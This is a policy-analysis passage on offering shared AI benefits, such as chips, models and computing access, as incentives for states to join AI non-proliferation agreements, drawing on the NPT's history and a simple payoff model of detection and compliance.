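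Countries that provide a benefit want to be able to stop it at once, but recipients want assurance that nobody can stop it for bad reasons. A country that has planned its hospitals around a foreign AI service may be worse off after losing the service than if it had never had it, so a provider could use the threat of withdrawal to coerce it. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing. States could limit it by letting a neutral host run the computers, and by agreeing beforehand what counts as a violation and how much notice a recipient gets.

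Sharing can also make a race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which giving technology to a lagging state narrows the gap, so a state that had given up on winning starts to compete again. Under MAIM, even a defensive gift such as tools for repairing software would weaken the threat that restrains a rival, because well-repaired software is harder to sabotage. Yet these tools look like a natural next step for the United States, which already shares data with China to prevent satellite collisions.

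### What MAIM and the draft treaty offer

Under MAIM, a complying state mainly keeps what it already has. It may go on selling permitted AI, and nobody sabotages its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also promise a later share of superintelligence's benefits, but they don't say how large it would be.

They expect advanced chips to define a nation's strength, because AI agents running on those chips would do the work of a skilled labour force. If they are right, a country that accepts fewer chips than its rival also accepts a smaller workforce, perhaps permanently, and would want more than a vague share of future wealth in return.

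The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more specific. It would allow only members to own or operate AI chip clusters that would be dangerous without supervision, and its technical body would normally approve chip sales between members. This would remove one barrier to American chip sales to China, although the draft would not oblige American companies to sell or their government to allow it.

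Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment because a factory can make chips for years after its owner leaves the treaty. Each transfer needs the Executive Council's consensus, so Washington could keep the best machines from China. But the rule also covers transfers within a country, so Beijing could apparently stop a new machine from reaching a factory in Arizona, and American negotiators would probably object to that.

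The draft has no fund and no shared income. Members can access models that others have trained only if the owner agrees, and the Council may cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as ways to attract members, but under the draft's articles the reward for joining is mostly permission to keep using AI under supervision.

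That reason to join is strong for countries with large data centres but weak for those with none. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member states and use existing models through them. The commentary says members could ban this too if necessary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals that would go further by making certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Either measure would make membership more valuable by making conditions worse for non-members, which many governments would not call a benefit.

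### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the largest attempt so far to exchange technology for restraint. Belfield (2024) proposes an AI counterpart to the treaty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

It grew out of an offer with fewer conditions. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The proposal led to the IAEA, which never held the large store of uranium he had imagined. Instead, under the Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries in return for promises to use them peacefully. It was partly competing with the Soviet Union, which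 made similar offers.

Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article V also promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals, but nobody ever provided these.

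Some evidence indicates that the offer drew states in. Mexico and others pressed to strengthen Article IV during the negotiations, which suggests they valued it. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, when Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. Egypt waited until 1981, when it was hoping to buy nuclear power stations. North Korea joined in 1985 because the Soviet Union required it before supplying reactors.

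These cases show that a supplier can sometimes get a state to sign in exchange for nuclear technology, but they don't show that technology explains why 191 states joined. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations, and many members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan cared a great deal about their nuclear industries, but they also had American protection. Benefits are also a poor reason to join if outsiders can get them too, and for years suppliers sold reactors to countries outside the treaty. Pakistan got one from Canada without joining. India stayed out as well, and in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to trade with it anyway.

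India is also the best-known case of a country using civil nuclear help to make an explosive device. Canada gave it a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water to run it, and India promised to use both peacefully. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but this did not recover what India already had, and the reactor kept running until 2010.

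For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they later faced a military threat. He argues that civil aid leaves a country with trained engineers and working equipment, which make a bomb seem cheaper and quicker to build, so a frightened leader is more likely to try.

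Critics doubt that ordinary civil help contributes so much to the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for reactors, which would produce the same correlation, although Fuhrmann tried to account for this. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) points to a narrower kind of assistance, such as weapon designs, bomb-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. On that view, a supplier could safely sell power stations if it withheld these.

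Nicholas Miller challenges the pattern more directly in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A programme makes it easier to build a bomb, but it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence agencies and depends on a supply of fuel and reactors that the country could lose. South Korea, for example, had arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but dropped the purchase in 1976, soon after ratifying the treaty, when the United States threatened its civil nuclear programme.

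Fuhrmann and Miller are probably both partly right, since the same assistance can increase both a country's ability to cheat and its reasons not to. Which effect is stronger depends on what the supplier provides and whether the country still depends on it afterward. Power stations need fuel every year or two, so a country that imports its fuel must keep buying from a supplier. The supplier has much less influence if the country can run its reactor for decades on its own uranium.

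AI chips fall in between. They are typically useful for only a few years, so buyers need regular replacements. But chips bought for drug research could be switched to training a banned model the same day, whereas power station fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. An AI version of Article IV would therefore need to include monitoring of the shared chips from the first day, which nuclear suppliers in the 1950s often did without.

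### A benefit in the payoff example

In the 100-unit example, a state got 50 for complying, 95 for cheating successfully and 40 if caught, so compliance required at least an 82% chance of detection. Suppose each complying state also receives a benefit worth 15 units, which any cheater loses. If $q$ is the detection rate, compliance now pays when

$$50 + 15 \ge 95 - 55q, \quad\text{that is, when } q \ge \tfrac{30}{55} \approx 55\%.$$

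In the earlier illustration, spies alone detected 60% of cheating, which would now be enough to sustain the agreement without inspections. A surprise attack would also be less tempting if the attacker lost the benefit too, because it would need more than a 45% chance of crippling the rival to be worthwhile, up from 18%. Shared benefits could therefore reduce the reliance on inspections, which reveal targets.

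The calculation leaves out a good deal, however. It assumes that a cheat loses the benefit even if nobody catches it. In practice, an undetected cheat would go on collecting. If only caught cheats lose the 15 units, the condition becomes

$$65 \ge 40q + 110(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q \ge \tfrac{45}{70} \approx 64\%.$$

It also assumes that sabotage always works. If hardened facilities defeat it half the time, a caught cheat still expects 67.5 units, more than the 65 it would get by complying. Even perfect detection would then be enough only if the benefit were worth at least 17.5 units.

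A state that thinks the benefits have only a 50% chance of continuing should value them at 7.5, which raises the required detection rate in the first calculation back up to 68%. The example also leaves out any harm the benefits could do. Chips that help a cheat finish sooner would leave less time to catch it, so sharing them might lower the actual detection rate as well as the required one.

The most awkward omission is the source of the 15 units. If the United States pays them to China, China has 65 and a good reason to comply. But the United States has only 35, less than the 40 it would get from mutual sabotage, so it wouldn't sign. Such a payment can correct an unequal bargain, but it can't make two equal rivals both more willing to comply. For that, the agreement has to create a new benefit, perhaps trade in permitted AI that neither side would risk allowing without inspections.

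### Chips and open models in 2026

Access to chips seems like the obvious benefit for Washington to offer China. Washington has restricted China's chip purchases for years, so it could offer this by lifting restrictions, without asking Congress for money. The United States gave Iran sanctions relief in much the same way, but that case also showed how quickly a later president can take such a benefit back.

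But an offer is worth only what the other side would give up for it. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could already buy. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* that Nvidia's August forecast of $108 billion in quarterly revenue assumed no sales to Chinese data centres. That assumption may reflect government policy in either country as much as demand. Chinese buyers may also dislike paying for second-best chips, worry about hidden functions, or expect Washington to cut them off. So Washington might value its offer at 15 units while Beijing values it at 3. In the payoff example, a benefit of 3 lowers the required detection rate only to 76%.

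The United States could offer better chips. China would probably value these more because they would help it catch up, but an American president would hesitate to sell them for the same reason. Renting them out in monitored data centres abroad would be safer, since the host could switch off access after a violation. The American chip rules of November 2026 instead restricted that kind of access for Chinese companies. This makes sense as a way to stay ahead, but it removes one of the few benefits that would be easy to withdraw.

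Washington could in theory also offer China access to American models. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded the country when Dennis and colleagues checked in January 2025. But China now has strong models of its own, and its companies give many of them away. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index of general ability with 58 in late September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best downloadable model. That gap of nearly 12 points could matter a great deal in difficult scientific work, but the free model may well be good enough for a clinic or a school.

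This affects countries outside the race even more than it affects China. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that US-China rivalry already influences how AI's benefits spread. A government choosing between the two can pay for a better American service that it might lose in a dispute, or download a Chinese model and keep it. Threatening to cut off its access to American models therefore won't put much pressure on it. Dennis and colleagues expected something like this when they warned that benefit sharing might be redundant if the market spreads AI widely anyway.

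An agreement that stopped large training runs would also stop the supply of better free models, so countries that now get these models for free would have reason to ask for compensation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people already risk missing out on AI's benefits, and that no systematic arrangements exist to prevent this. Help with electricity, internet connections and computing time would meet much of that need without spreading the most dangerous AI abilities, and neither power would have to give its rival anything.

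The most promising offer to China is probably to rent it better computing power than it can buy now, housed in a third country that both Washington and Beijing trust. The host could renew access every few months as long as inspections went well. Washington would have to reverse its rules to make the offer, and Beijing would have to let its companies depend on machines that someone else could turn off.
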